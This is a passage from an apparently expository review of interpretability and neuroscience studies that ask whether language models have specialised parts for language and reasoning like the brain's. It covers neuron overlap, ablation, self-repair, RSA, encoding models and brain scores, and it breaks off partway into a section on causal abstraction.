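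The estimate assumes that a neuron's effect changes linearly with its activity. This is often wrong, so Hanna and colleagues averaged the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

The next step is to compare the sets of highest-scoring components for each task. The Jaccard overlap of two sets is the number of components in both, divided by the number in at least one. If each set has 1,000 neurons and 100 are in both, the overlap is 100/1,900, or 5.3%.

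Cross-task ablation then tests whether the neurons found with one task matter for another. Suppose researchers have found the top neurons for subject–verb agreement. They give the model "Some customers know these", which should be followed by "men", but set those neurons to the activity they have after "Some customers know this". If the model now prefers "man", the neurons also matter for agreement between determiners and nouns.

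### Little overlap, but some transfer

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their five formal tasks included subject–verb agreement, choosing between "he" and "she", and forming the plural of invented words such as "trult". The functional tasks included recalling capital cities, choosing a year later than a given one, and remembering which object is in which box. For each task, they built a circuit by adding connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks, in order of estimated importance, until it recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

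If the models had a single part for language, as the brain seems to, their formal circuits should overlap a lot with each other and little with the functional ones. The median overlap was 15% between two formal circuits, 11% between two functional circuits, and 11% between a formal circuit and a functional one. The largest overlaps were between circuits for much more closely related tasks. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlapped by 43%, and the circuits for three tasks that involve keeping track of a situation overlapped by 27% on average.

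Some overlap between formal and functional circuits might arise only because the functional tasks were written in sentences. To check this, the team gave one model bare sums such as "25 + 3 =" and a task of repeating random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal ones by about 9%. All the circuits also shared some connections, mostly between feed-forward blocks, but leaving these out lowered the median overlap only from 11% to 10%.

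The team then measured how well the circuit for one task could do another, which they call cross-task faithfulness. They kept one task's circuit intact, gave everything outside it the activity from the alternative input, and tested the model on a different task. The score is:

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Here m is the intact model's preference for the right answer, m_0 is its preference when everything has the alternative activity, and m_C is its preference when only the circuit is intact. If these values are 4, −4 and 0, the circuit scores 4/8, or 0.5.

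The median score was 0.11 from one formal task to another and 0.14 from one functional task to another. Between the two groups, it was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When the team grouped tasks by these scores, the five formal tasks formed their own cluster, which had not happened when the team grouped them by overlap. The separation was even clearer when the team repeated the analysis with whole components or single units instead of connections.

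Hanna and colleagues consider transfer a valid measure of similarity because it gives more weight to the most important connections. Low overlap need not mean different mechanisms. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that models carry out six instruction-following tasks in the same general way, although the tasks share few of their most important components. But a score of 0.11 means that a circuit for one formal task can do very little of another. The formal tasks resemble one another somewhat, which is a much weaker claim than that they all depend on one part.

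### Four groups of neurons

Han and colleagues studied six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered the four domains that neuroscientists associate with the brain's language, multiple demand, intuitive physics and theory of mind networks. In one physical task, the model decides whether an object will float or sink. In one social task, it decides how someone feels after winning or losing a competition. They used only tasks on which a model got both versions right in at least 60% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

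The overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps sorted the tasks into groups that closely matched the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers set the number of groups to four, so the algorithm determined only which tasks belonged together.

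Ablating one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The results varied a good deal between domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on the domain's other tasks | Drop on tasks in other domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
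| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Language is the most distinct domain. Ablating neurons from the other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points, so language and reasoning form a double dissociation. The dissociation holds within each model, so it does not require the assumption neuropsychologists make that two patients once had the same mental architecture. It is the best evidence so far that language models have specialised parts of roughly the kind the analogy predicts. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the drops in accuracy was not statistically significant.

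The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, because 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs consist of two formal reasoning tasks. If each domain counted equally, the average drop within a domain would be about 19 points instead of 25.9, still far more than the drop across domains.

### Why the results differ

The two sets of results seem to conflict partly because the researchers selected different numbers of components. When Han and colleagues widened their selection from the top 0.1% of neurons to the top 5%, the overlap became 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, so the ratio fell from 4.3 to 1.4. Specialisation is therefore strongest among the neurons with the largest estimated effects. Hanna and colleagues needed enough components to recover most of the model's performance, and their circuits of single units took up about a quarter of the model.

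The two studies also compared different components. A feed-forward block in the larger models contains about 30,000 neurons, so two tasks could use entirely different neurons in a block and still appear to use the same component. Hanna and colleagues also ran a finer analysis of single units, but these were numbers in a component's output, not the hidden neurons that Han and colleagues studied. Han and colleagues left attention out of their analysis, which may have made the models look more divided than they are. *RACE* (2026) selected the top 1% of units for mathematics, programming and ordinary text. About 26% of the selected attention units were common to all three, and the shared proportion of feed-forward neurons was consistently lower.

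The choice of tasks matters too. Five of the eight language tasks in the larger study test agreement, and three of those are versions of matching "this" or "these" to a noun. Kryvosheieva and colleagues had already found that different types of agreement share more units than other points of grammar do. Hanna and colleagues used five formal tasks, only two of which test agreement. Their functional group combines remembering facts, following a situation and comparing numbers, and there was little reason to expect all of these to use the same components.

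Jaccard overlap is hard to interpret when the sets differ in size. On average, the circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections, compared with 3.00% for a task about coloured objects. Even if the first circuit lay entirely inside the second, their Jaccard overlap would be only 24%. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the same number of neurons for every task.

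### How much overlap to expect

An overlap of 12.9% between tasks that supposedly depend on the same part is far higher than chance would produce, though it may sound low. If a model has N neurons, two random sets of 0.1% will share 0.001 × 0.001 × N neurons on average. Together the sets contain about 0.002 × N neurons, so the expected overlap is about 0.05%. This comparison is fair because the figures from Han and colleagues are raw overlaps. They normalised the values only for one diagram.

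Tasks in different domains therefore overlap about 60 times as much as random sets would. In a model with 2,000 selected neurons per task, two tasks would share about 457 neurons if they belonged to the same domain, about 117 if they did not, and 2 by chance. The researchers describe the domains as largely distinct, but they do share some neurons, some of which may have general functions such as following the format of a question. Physical reasoning overlaps most with the other domains, perhaps partly because most of its tasks begin with two worked examples, as do three of the social tasks.

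Random sets may also be the wrong baseline. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained a model with 410 million parameters from scratch and applied attribution patching at every step. They compared the task of matching "this" or "these" to a regular noun with the same task for an irregular noun. Before training, when all the connection strengths were still random, the two tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons, compared with 1% expected by chance. A third version, with an adjective before the noun, shared less than 3% with either. The network's design and the wording of the tasks had produced both the large overlap and the separation of the third version without any learning.

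Training still greatly increased the overlap between some tasks. Within 85 steps, the first two tasks shared more than half of their top neurons. The physical reasoning tasks, which this model had not learned to do, overlapped with one another hardly more than with tasks from other domains. Li and Li suggest that overlap grows beyond its starting level only in domains the model is learning. They also argue that the divisions cannot originate from a need to avoid interference, because some exist before learning starts. That seems right for the initial divisions, but interference could still explain how the divisions develop.

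These results come from one small model in the earliest stage of training, and mostly from one grammatical construction. They do suggest that measuring the same overlaps in untrained copies of the larger models would be a useful control.

### Shared reasoning or shared wording

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, and a model might use the same neurons for them for that reason alone. Han and colleagues tested this in several ways.

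One control was GPT-2, which got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time for language but less than 10% in each reasoning domain. It usually gave the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, but without the language tasks the ratio was 1.6 and barely significant. So the stimuli and method do not produce the four groups in every model. However, when a model gives the same answer to both versions, there is little task performance for attribution patching to trace. The GPT-2 results therefore cannot show whether a larger model, with a finer grasp of meaning, would group problems by topic.

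The researchers also tried to recover the domains from the text alone. Clustering the tasks by shared vocabulary scored 0.12 for agreement with the four domains, and clustering them by sentence meaning scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. They then estimated how much more the neurons for two tasks overlap when the tasks belong to the same domain, after controlling for text similarity. The difference was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with three measures of similarity, but only 0.14 with the measure based on sentence meaning. This smaller difference was still statistically significant, but similarity of meaning may explain a good part of the apparent effect of domain. Wording can't explain everything, though, because sums written in symbols and in words depended on many of the same neurons.

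In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for neurons that were active mainly for one topic or language in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They calculated what share of each neuron's activity came from each of four domains, and looked for shares above 60%. For example, a neuron with an average activity of 3 for Chinese and 0.5 each for English, Spanish and computer code would have a share of 67% for Chinese.

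When the domains were languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed. Setting the top 2% for each domain to zero severely damaged the model's performance on that domain and barely affected the others. Compared with ablating random neurons, ablating the Chinese neurons in the largest model reduced the probability it typically gave to the correct next token by a factor of about 5,000 on Chinese text and by about 1% on English text.

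When the domains were groups of academic subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities, none of the 939,008 neurons passed. A probe could still identify the subject from the model's activity more than 85% of the time. Compared with ablating random neurons, ablating a subject's top neurons lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 points on that subject and by 3 to 8 points on the others. Armstrong and colleagues describe this damage as not selective, but the averages are consistent with some weak specialisation. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) also reports that in the middle layers of a model, similar subjects activate more of the same neurons than dissimilar ones do.

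The sets of neurons for different subjects hardly overlapped either. Most pairs overlapped by less than 0.2%, whereas random sets of that size would overlap by about 1%. The selection rule almost guarantees this, because a neuron with an unusually large share for one subject can rarely have one for another. Low overlap is therefore poor evidence of specialised parts unless ablation confirms the specialisation.

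Armstrong and colleagues conclude that specialised neurons form only where parts of the training text use different tokens. Predicting Spanish and predicting Chinese are much the same task, so different wording was apparently enough to produce separate parts of the network. The four domains of Han and colleagues could be a milder case of this, although biology and history also use different words and did not produce such neurons. This suggests that differences in topic within English are not enough. The comparison is loose, since the subject study used smaller models and chose neurons by their activity instead of their effect on the answer.

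One of their results fits the idea that models group tasks by the kind of reasoning involved. Ablating the neurons for code lowered accuracy on mathematical problems written in English by 16 to 24 points more than ablating random neurons. Ablating the neurons for English had a smaller effect in all three models. The test used only 150 problems, and in one model ablating random neurons raised the score by 5 points, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, people use the multiple demand network for both arithmetic and code, and the models seem to link the two as well.

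Han and colleagues assigned each task to a domain based on what neuroscientists know about the four brain networks in general, and they acknowledge that no one has scanned people's brains during many of the tasks. Their result therefore shows that models group tasks roughly as researchers expect the brain to. If deduction and arithmetic depend on different brain areas, as the scans by Kean and colleagues suggest, a model that groups the two differs from the brain in this respect.

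### What the contrast leaves out

Language neurons had little effect on reasoning, but a model may still need to process language in order to reason. Like a localiser, attribution patching misses neurons that work the same way in both conditions, such as neuron C in the example. Many of the neurons that parse a question may be of this kind. Han and colleagues also measured attribution only at the last token before the answer, so they did not count the work that neurons did on earlier words.

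The neurons that determine whether a model outputs "is" or "are" turned out to be mostly different from those that determine whether it outputs 101 or 102. This division of labour is real, but narrower than the one in people. Researchers locate the human language network by contrasting sentences with non-words, which is a much broader contrast than changing "key" to "keys".

### The choice of replacement activity

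How much damage an ablation does depends on what replaces the neurons' normal activity. Han and colleagues compared three replacements in one model with 32 billion parameters. Each cell gives the drop in percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, then on tasks in other domains:

| Neurons ablated | Activity from the alternative input | Average activity | Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
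| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The pattern is reassuringly the same in every column, but activity from the alternative input both removes information and pushes the model towards the wrong answer. With average activity instead, the drop within a domain was never more than 8 points. The selected neurons matter more for their own domain than for others, but the model can usually do the tasks without their normal activity, so they are at most a small part of what the domain depends on.

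Replacing activity with zero is riskiest for unusually active units. Hanna and colleagues point out that some units are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer, and that even recording the values of these units imprecisely can ruin a model's performance. They suspect that the language localiser selected some of them, in which case zeroing them would have impaired the models' language even if they had no special role in it. The localiser's ranking accounts for how much each unit's activity varies, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

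### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer often led another to compensate, which researchers call self-repair.

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), a model had to complete "John gave a drink to" with the right name. After researchers ablated the three main attention heads that copy the name, two other kinds of head made up for some of the loss. Backup heads, which had contributed little before, began to support the right name. Negative heads, which had been suppressing it, did so less strongly. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar compensation on ordinary text in several models, although it was imperfect and varied a lot.

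*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that most compensation comes from counterweights, rather than from backup heads that switch on when another component is removed. A counterweight always opposes another component in proportion to that component's signal. Suppose one neuron adds 5 points to the right answer, a counterweight takes away 2 in response, and the rest of the network adds 4, for a total of 7. Removing the neuron's signal also removes the opposition to it, so the total falls to 4. The loss is 3 points instead of 5, without any component switching on.

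They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models by varying the signal in one or two important neurons. On their scale, 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no information about the answer, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. If compensating components switched on only after damage, their contribution would stay level and then jump at some point. For most components it changed in a straight line:

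contribution = own contribution + slope × signal

A counterweight has a negative slope. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers had selected components that write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion may differ for other components.

On the same scale, the table's replacement with activity from the alternative input sets the signal to −1, which is twice as far from normal as removing the information. Replacement with zero or average activity can set the signal to different values for different inputs, so two ablation studies may have disturbed their models by very different amounts.

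Because other parts of a network can compensate for ablated neurons (self-repair), a small drop in performance is weak evidence that a task does not depend on those neurons. Without this compensation, the drops might be larger both across and within domains, so it's hard to say how the ratio between them would change.

Studies of animals face a similar problem. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a brain region involved in singing in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing the region disrupts the song immediately, but birds recover their song after the region is permanently destroyed. The immediate disruption seems to come partly from the shock to other circuits, and does not show that the bird needs the region to sing.

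### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a system people already understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether the processor could still start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games, and some of these were necessary only for Donkey Kong.

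Each transistor helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, so it would be misleading to call the transistors that only Donkey Kong depends on "Donkey Kong transistors". Donkey Kong may just happen to need an operation that the other two games do not. Jonas and Kording thought such results would probably not generalise to other games.

The neurons that Han and colleagues identified with one task also affected other tasks in the same domain, which might well not be true of a transistor identified with Donkey Kong. But the name of the domain may still be the wrong description of what the neurons do. Neurons that matter for sums, logic and code might hold intermediate results or compare two symbols, and we would call them "formal reasoning" neurons only because those were the tasks tested. Plaut's network is a reason for the same caution, since it had no separate modules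 for concrete and abstract words.

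## Comparing representations in language models and brains

Researchers can also give a person and a language model the same sentences and compare their representations, meaning the patterns of activity with which each responds to different stimuli. One difficulty is that brain scans measure activity in voxels, which are small cubes of tissue, and no voxel has an obvious counterpart among a transformer's units. There are two main ways around this.

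### Representational similarity analysis

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008. It compares which stimuli each system treats as alike, so nobody has to match voxels with units. Suppose a person and a model read four words while we record two voxels and three units. These numbers are invented:

| Word | Two voxels | Three units |
| --- | --- | --- |
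| dog | 4, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| cat | 5, 1 | 1, 2, 2 |
| hammer | 1, 3 | 3, 0, 4 |
| saw | 1, 5 | 4, 0, 4 |

For each system, we calculate how much the responses to each pair of words differ. One simple measure adds up the differences over all the voxels or units. For "dog" and "hammer", this gives 3 + 2 = 5 in the brain and 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 in the model. The full list is:

| Pair | Difference in the brain | Difference in the model |
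| --- | --- | --- |
| dog, cat | 1 | 2 |
| dog, hammer | 5 | 8 |
| dog, saw | 7 | 9 |
| cat, hammer | 6 | 6 |
| cat, saw | 8 | 7 |
| hammer, saw | 2 | 1 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns, which gives 0.87. The correlation is high because, in both systems, the two animals produce similar responses, as do the two tools, while an animal and a tool produce different responses.

Real studies use many more stimuli. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, used scans of 17 people who thought about 180 concepts, which gives 16,110 pairs of concepts. The participants saw each concept in sentences, in clouds of related words and alongside pictures. The representations in all 15 models tested were significantly similar to those in the brain areas under study.

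### Encoding models

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a language model's activity. Researchers build and score one in four steps:

1. Record each voxel's response as people read or hear a set of sentences, and record the activity of one of the language model's layers on the same sentences.
2. Set some sentences aside. Using the rest, find the weighted sum of the model's units that best predicts each voxel's response.
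3. Use those weights to predict the responses to the sentences set aside, and correlate the predictions with the real responses.
4. Divide the correlation by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score that anyone could expect from such noisy recordings. The result is often called a brain score.

The regression needs a safeguard against fitting noise. Each layer of GPT2-XL, a model that many of these studies use, produces 1,600 numbers, but one popular dataset has only 384 sentences. With more weights than sentences, a regression can fit the training data perfectly and still predict nothing. Most researchers therefore use ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

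‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖²

where y is the voxel's responses and X is the model's activity. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights, more heavily when α is larger.

One way to estimate the noise ceiling is to predict one person's brain activity from other people's. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used this method in *From Language to Cognition* and got ceilings between 0.086 and 0.559 for different sets of brain recordings. A model's score is its raw correlation divided by the ceiling, so a correlation of 0.072 becomes a score of 0.5 if the ceiling is 0.144. A correlation of 0.144 accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the recordings, so a model with a perfect score can still leave most of the variance unexplained.

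### The main findings

In the best-known study, *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL predicted the recordings best, and in one dataset it accounted for 100% of the variance that could be explained given the noise in the data. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT2-XL, may be optimised to predict the next word. Untrained models, whose connection strengths were still random, also predicted brain activity well, which suggested that the transformer's design might itself be somewhat brain-like.

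AlKhamissi and colleagues investigated which of a model's abilities accompany a high brain score. They tested eight Pythia models at 34 points in training, using five sets of recordings from the human language network. Brain scores hardly changed over the first 128 million tokens, rose sharply until about 8 billion, and then levelled off, although training continued to 300 billion. Performance on tests of grammar (formal competence) also levelled off early, whereas performance on tests of world knowledge and reasoning (functional competence) kept improving. Brain scores followed formal competence significantly more closely.

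We would expect this if the language network mainly handles language and not reasoning. It is weaker evidence about the models, because anything else that levelled off after a few billion tokens would have followed the brain scores just as closely. Apart from a control test on an early visual area, the researchers looked only at the language network, and participants only read or listened to sentences and stories. The study therefore could not have found a match between the models' reasoning and the brain's.

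Scores also vary greatly between datasets. The average score of SmolLM2, a model from another family, stayed close to 0.5 as training went from 250 billion to 4 trillion tokens. But the model scored about 1 on one dataset, sometimes exceeding the noise ceiling, and never more than 0.05 on another.

Sourati and colleagues looked beyond the language network. They made six versions of each of three models, by prompting or by fine-tuning (further training on selected text). The versions specialised in sensory, spatial, numerical, social and abstract content, and in reasoning. They then ranked the six versions by how well each predicted activity in a given brain region, relative to the rest of the brain. If specialisation made no difference, the version whose specialism matched the region would have an average rank of 3.5.

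The matching version ranked better than that on average in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and the difference was significant in 12. In the clearest case, which had only three participants, it ranked first or second in every region. Over all 62 participants, its average rank was between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on the model and method. Its correlation with activity in the matching region was only about 0.001 higher than that of the other versions.

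Controls suggest this small effect is real. Fine-tuning on pirate English changed the models' activity more than the specialised training did, but did not produce the same pattern. Specialised prompts also worked better than lists of each domain's vocabulary in seven of nine comparisons.

### How simple cues can produce a high score

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the three datasets from 2021, concentrating on one in which people read passages of three or four sentences. Earlier studies had chosen the test sentences at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from the same passage in the training set. Brain activity changes slowly and neighbouring sentences share a topic, so a regression can do well by predicting that the response to the third sentence resembles the responses to the second and fourth.

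To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that contained no information about language, only about which sentences were close together in the same passage. With the random split, it outperformed GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. Keeping whole passages together also reversed the ranking of the layers, so that the middle layers predicted brain activity best instead of the early and late ones.

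The scores of untrained models also had a simple explanation. When whole passages were kept together, a sentence's length and its position in the passage predicted brain activity better than any combination of predictors that included untrained GPT2-XL. Even a random network's activity reflects sentence length when it is summed over all the words, because longer sentences produce larger sums. Length, position and a fixed vector for each word also explained most of the trained model's score, and word senses and sentence structure added a little.

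Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions for these datasets in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. Cues such as position and the rate at which words appear predicted brain activity about as well as trained language models did, and accounted for everything that untrained models could predict.

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, a co-author of the study by Sourati and colleagues, reviewed an earlier version of this work in *Open reviews* (2025). He called it "unequivocally correct" about the mistakes but warned against extending its criticism to the whole field. Many other teams had kept neighbouring data together, and some had controlled for word rate since 2016. The three datasets were also small and unusual. In one much larger study, with 100 people in one kind of scanner and 95 in another, models that predicted words better did predict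 brain activity better.

AlKhamissi and colleagues kept whole topics out of the training data, which halved the trained models' raw scores on the disputed dataset. Untrained models still scored about half as well as trained ones, which the researchers attribute to how transformers combine information from several words. But keeping topics apart does not remove cues such as length and position, because passages on a new topic also have first and second sentences. The simpler explanation by Feghhi and colleagues seems more likely for this dataset.

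### Confounds in the stimuli

RSA can also mislead when different properties of the stimuli are correlated. Suppose dog, cat, hammer and saw in the earlier example had appeared in sentences of 12, 11, 5 and 4 words, respectively. A program that only counted words would give differences of 1, 7, 8, 6, 7 and 1. These correlate with the brain's differences at 0.93, higher than the language model's 0.87, although the program has no information about which words name animals and which name tools.

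Marin Dujmović and colleagues described in *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (2022) how two systems can respond to different features and still appear alike if those features occur together in the stimuli. Adding more stimuli does not help if the new ones have the same confound. If the sentences about animals are all long and those about tools are all short, researchers would need some short sentences about animals and some long ones about tools to separate the effects of length and topic.

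### Guest and Martin's argument

Even if a study avoids every confound, its score is still a correlation. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that researchers often draw more from such correlations than they should. They reconstruct the reasoning like this:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, the model does what people do.
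2. This model correlates with the data.
3. So this model does what people do.

This argument is valid, but its first premise also implies that a model that does not do what people do will not correlate with the data. Image networks that mistake a slightly altered panda for a gibbon are a counterexample, because they do correlate with human data on ordinary photographs. Researchers who find such failures tend to say that the network needs better training or a better design. They keep the premise and accept the inference from success without accepting the matching inference from failure.

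Guest and Martin think that a model that works as the brain does should correlate with brain data, but that a correlation does not establish that a model works that way. They give the example of a clockwork clock and a digital clock with identical faces. Both show the same time, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the digital clock needs winding.

They reconstruct the reasoning as a deduction, though many researchers write only that a match "suggests" a shared mechanism. That weaker claim can be reasonable, depending on how likely a high score would be without a shared mechanism. When the test is poor, a high score can be quite likely without one, as the predictor with no information about language shows. Better controls make a high score stronger evidence. A low score can also be informative, since a model that worked like the brain should predict whatever is reliable in the recordings.

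The same issue arises in related debates. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) objects to treating the correlation between people's response times and the length of models' written reasoning as evidence that people and models reason alike. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* describes a case in which the models that best predicted neural activity conflicted with known properties of the brain circuit.

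### What the defenders claim

Some defenders make a more modest claim than the one Guest and Martin attack. From successful predictions of the language network's responses, Mahowald and colleagues conclude only that there is at least some correspondence. They explicitly do not claim a one-to-one match.

Parra (2026) tried to rule out trivial explanations for the correlations between language models and brains. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations survive after the models' activity is compressed into fewer dimensions, so they don't come merely from having many units. It also reports that they are specific to models trained on human language.

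A common complaint is that these studies compare one black box with another. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) addresses this by using a sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large catalogue. Many of these features have interpretable meanings, such as mentions of people or descriptions of scenery. The study compared these features, along with surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words in a sentence are, with brain scans of eight people who listened to 200 sentences.

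In the frontal parts of the language network, surprisal (how unexpected each word is) predicted activity relatively well on its own, and adding features for content helped little. Those features helped more in the temporal parts. Comparing the regions is more informative than a single score for the whole network. It shows that any system that estimates how unexpected words are could predict much of the frontal activity, whatever its internal organisation.

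In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while remaining good at predicting text, then compared them with similar models that still matched the brain. On more than 200 tasks, the models that no longer matched the brain did substantially worse. This is good evidence that language models share useful information with the brain, but it doesn't establish that they use it in the same way, because removing any information about what sentences mean would probably have harmed performance.

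### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola argued that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from pictures. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, text and pictures are different shadows of the same world, and capable networks may recover a similar model of it from either.

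The team offered three reasons. Networks that have to do more tasks have fewer solutions available, as in the contravariance principle. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

As evidence, Huh and colleagues compared language models with image models on pictures and their captions. For each item, they found the ten most similar items according to each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. Better language models agreed more with strong image models, but the highest score was about 0.16, or fewer than two shared items out of ten on average. With about 1,000 items, chance would give about 0.01. The models clearly agreed to some extent, but they were far from representing the world in the same way, and Huh and colleagues left open how to interpret the gap.

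In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) questioned the evidence that representations in different neural networks converge. They found that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores on many measures even if they have nothing relevant in common. To correct for this, they shuffled the stimuli to measure how high the scores would be by chance. After this correction, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but networks still agreed to some extent about which items are close neighbours.

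AlKhamissi and colleagues found a similar problem when comparing models with brains. One popular measure of overall similarity gave about the same score whether a model was given the real sentences or random tokens, and it ranked untrained models above trained ones. When encoding models used the same number of units from each language model, average brain scores fell slightly as the language models grew from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Other studies have found that larger models predict brain activity better, but larger models usually also provide more units for the regression. So there is no clear evidence that language models converge on the brain's representations as they grow.

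Flexible comparisons can also favour the wrong model. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which picture in a set was the odd one out. They then generated artificial judgements from each model and checked whether that model fitted them best. It did so less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgements. The reweighting that encoding models allow can make different representations hard to tell apart.

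### From a match to a division into parts

A good match with brain activity does not show whether a model has separate parts for language and reasoning. In the earlier example, one unit carried a + b and another carried a − b, where a was for arithmetic and b for grammar. A weighted sum of the two units can recover a or b. If activity in one brain region followed a and activity in another followed b, the model would therefore get perfect scores for both regions without having a specialised unit for either.

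RSA has the same limitation. If we measure the difference between two stimuli as a straight-line distance, mixing a and b in this way multiplies every distance by √2, so the resulting table of distances correlates perfectly with the table for a system that has one unit for a and another for b. Both methods can show that a model contains information like the brain's, but not that the model keeps different kinds of information in different components, or that it uses the information.

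A model that matches both the language network and brain areas that represent concepts need not have a separate part for each, because the regression used to predict brain activity can draw on the same units for both. Ryskina and colleagues found that models trained only on text predicted activity best in areas that responded consistently to a concept across sentences, word clouds and pictures, even when those areas responded only weakly to language. Sourati and colleagues made their models match different brain regions more closely by changing only the prompt, which leaves the connection strengths unchanged. The prompts may have made specialised neurons more active or changed a pattern spread over many unspecialised ones.

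Comparing a model with several brain regions at once is a more demanding test than comparing one region with one layer. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) applies this test to vision. Activity in one visual region predicts activity in some regions better than in others, and this pattern is much the same from person to person. A model that matches a region should therefore show the same pattern of similarity to the other regions. Very different models got nearly equal scores when the researchers compared one region with one layer at a time, but even the top-ranked models often failed to reproduce the pattern across regions.

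Researchers could use localisers to select one set of units for language and another for reasoning in a model, then test whether each set predicts its own brain network better than the other set does. That would be much better evidence that models and brains share this division than a high score for the whole model. AlKhamissi and colleagues explain that suitable brain recordings are scarce. The sentences in the public datasets do not reliably engage the multiple demand or theory of mind networks. Encoding models also need a separate response to each problem, but most studies of the multiple demand network report one average response to hard problems and one to easy problems.

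## Testing whether corresponding parts perform the same computation

If a language model adds 36 and 47 by carrying, some part of its activity must represent the carried 1, and removing that activity should change the answer from 83 to 73. The claim that two systems share a mechanism depends on predictions this specific, which neither a brain score nor a double dissociation can test.

Nobody knows the steps a brain goes through in enough detail to compare them directly with a model's, so researchers usually compare both with an algorithm. Psychologists look for an algorithm that explains how people behave, and other researchers check whether a network carries it out. Evidence that the network follows the algorithm is no evidence that people do, so the claim that both perform the same computation needs separate evidence for people and for the network.

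### Moving an intermediate result

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network follows an algorithm. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. A person might add the first two and then the third. The hypothesis is that the network does this too, so that its activity at some location represents S = a + b. The test has four steps:

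1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It answers 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the activity at the location that supposedly holds S. If the hypothesis is right, this activity stands for 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activity at that location with the saved activity.
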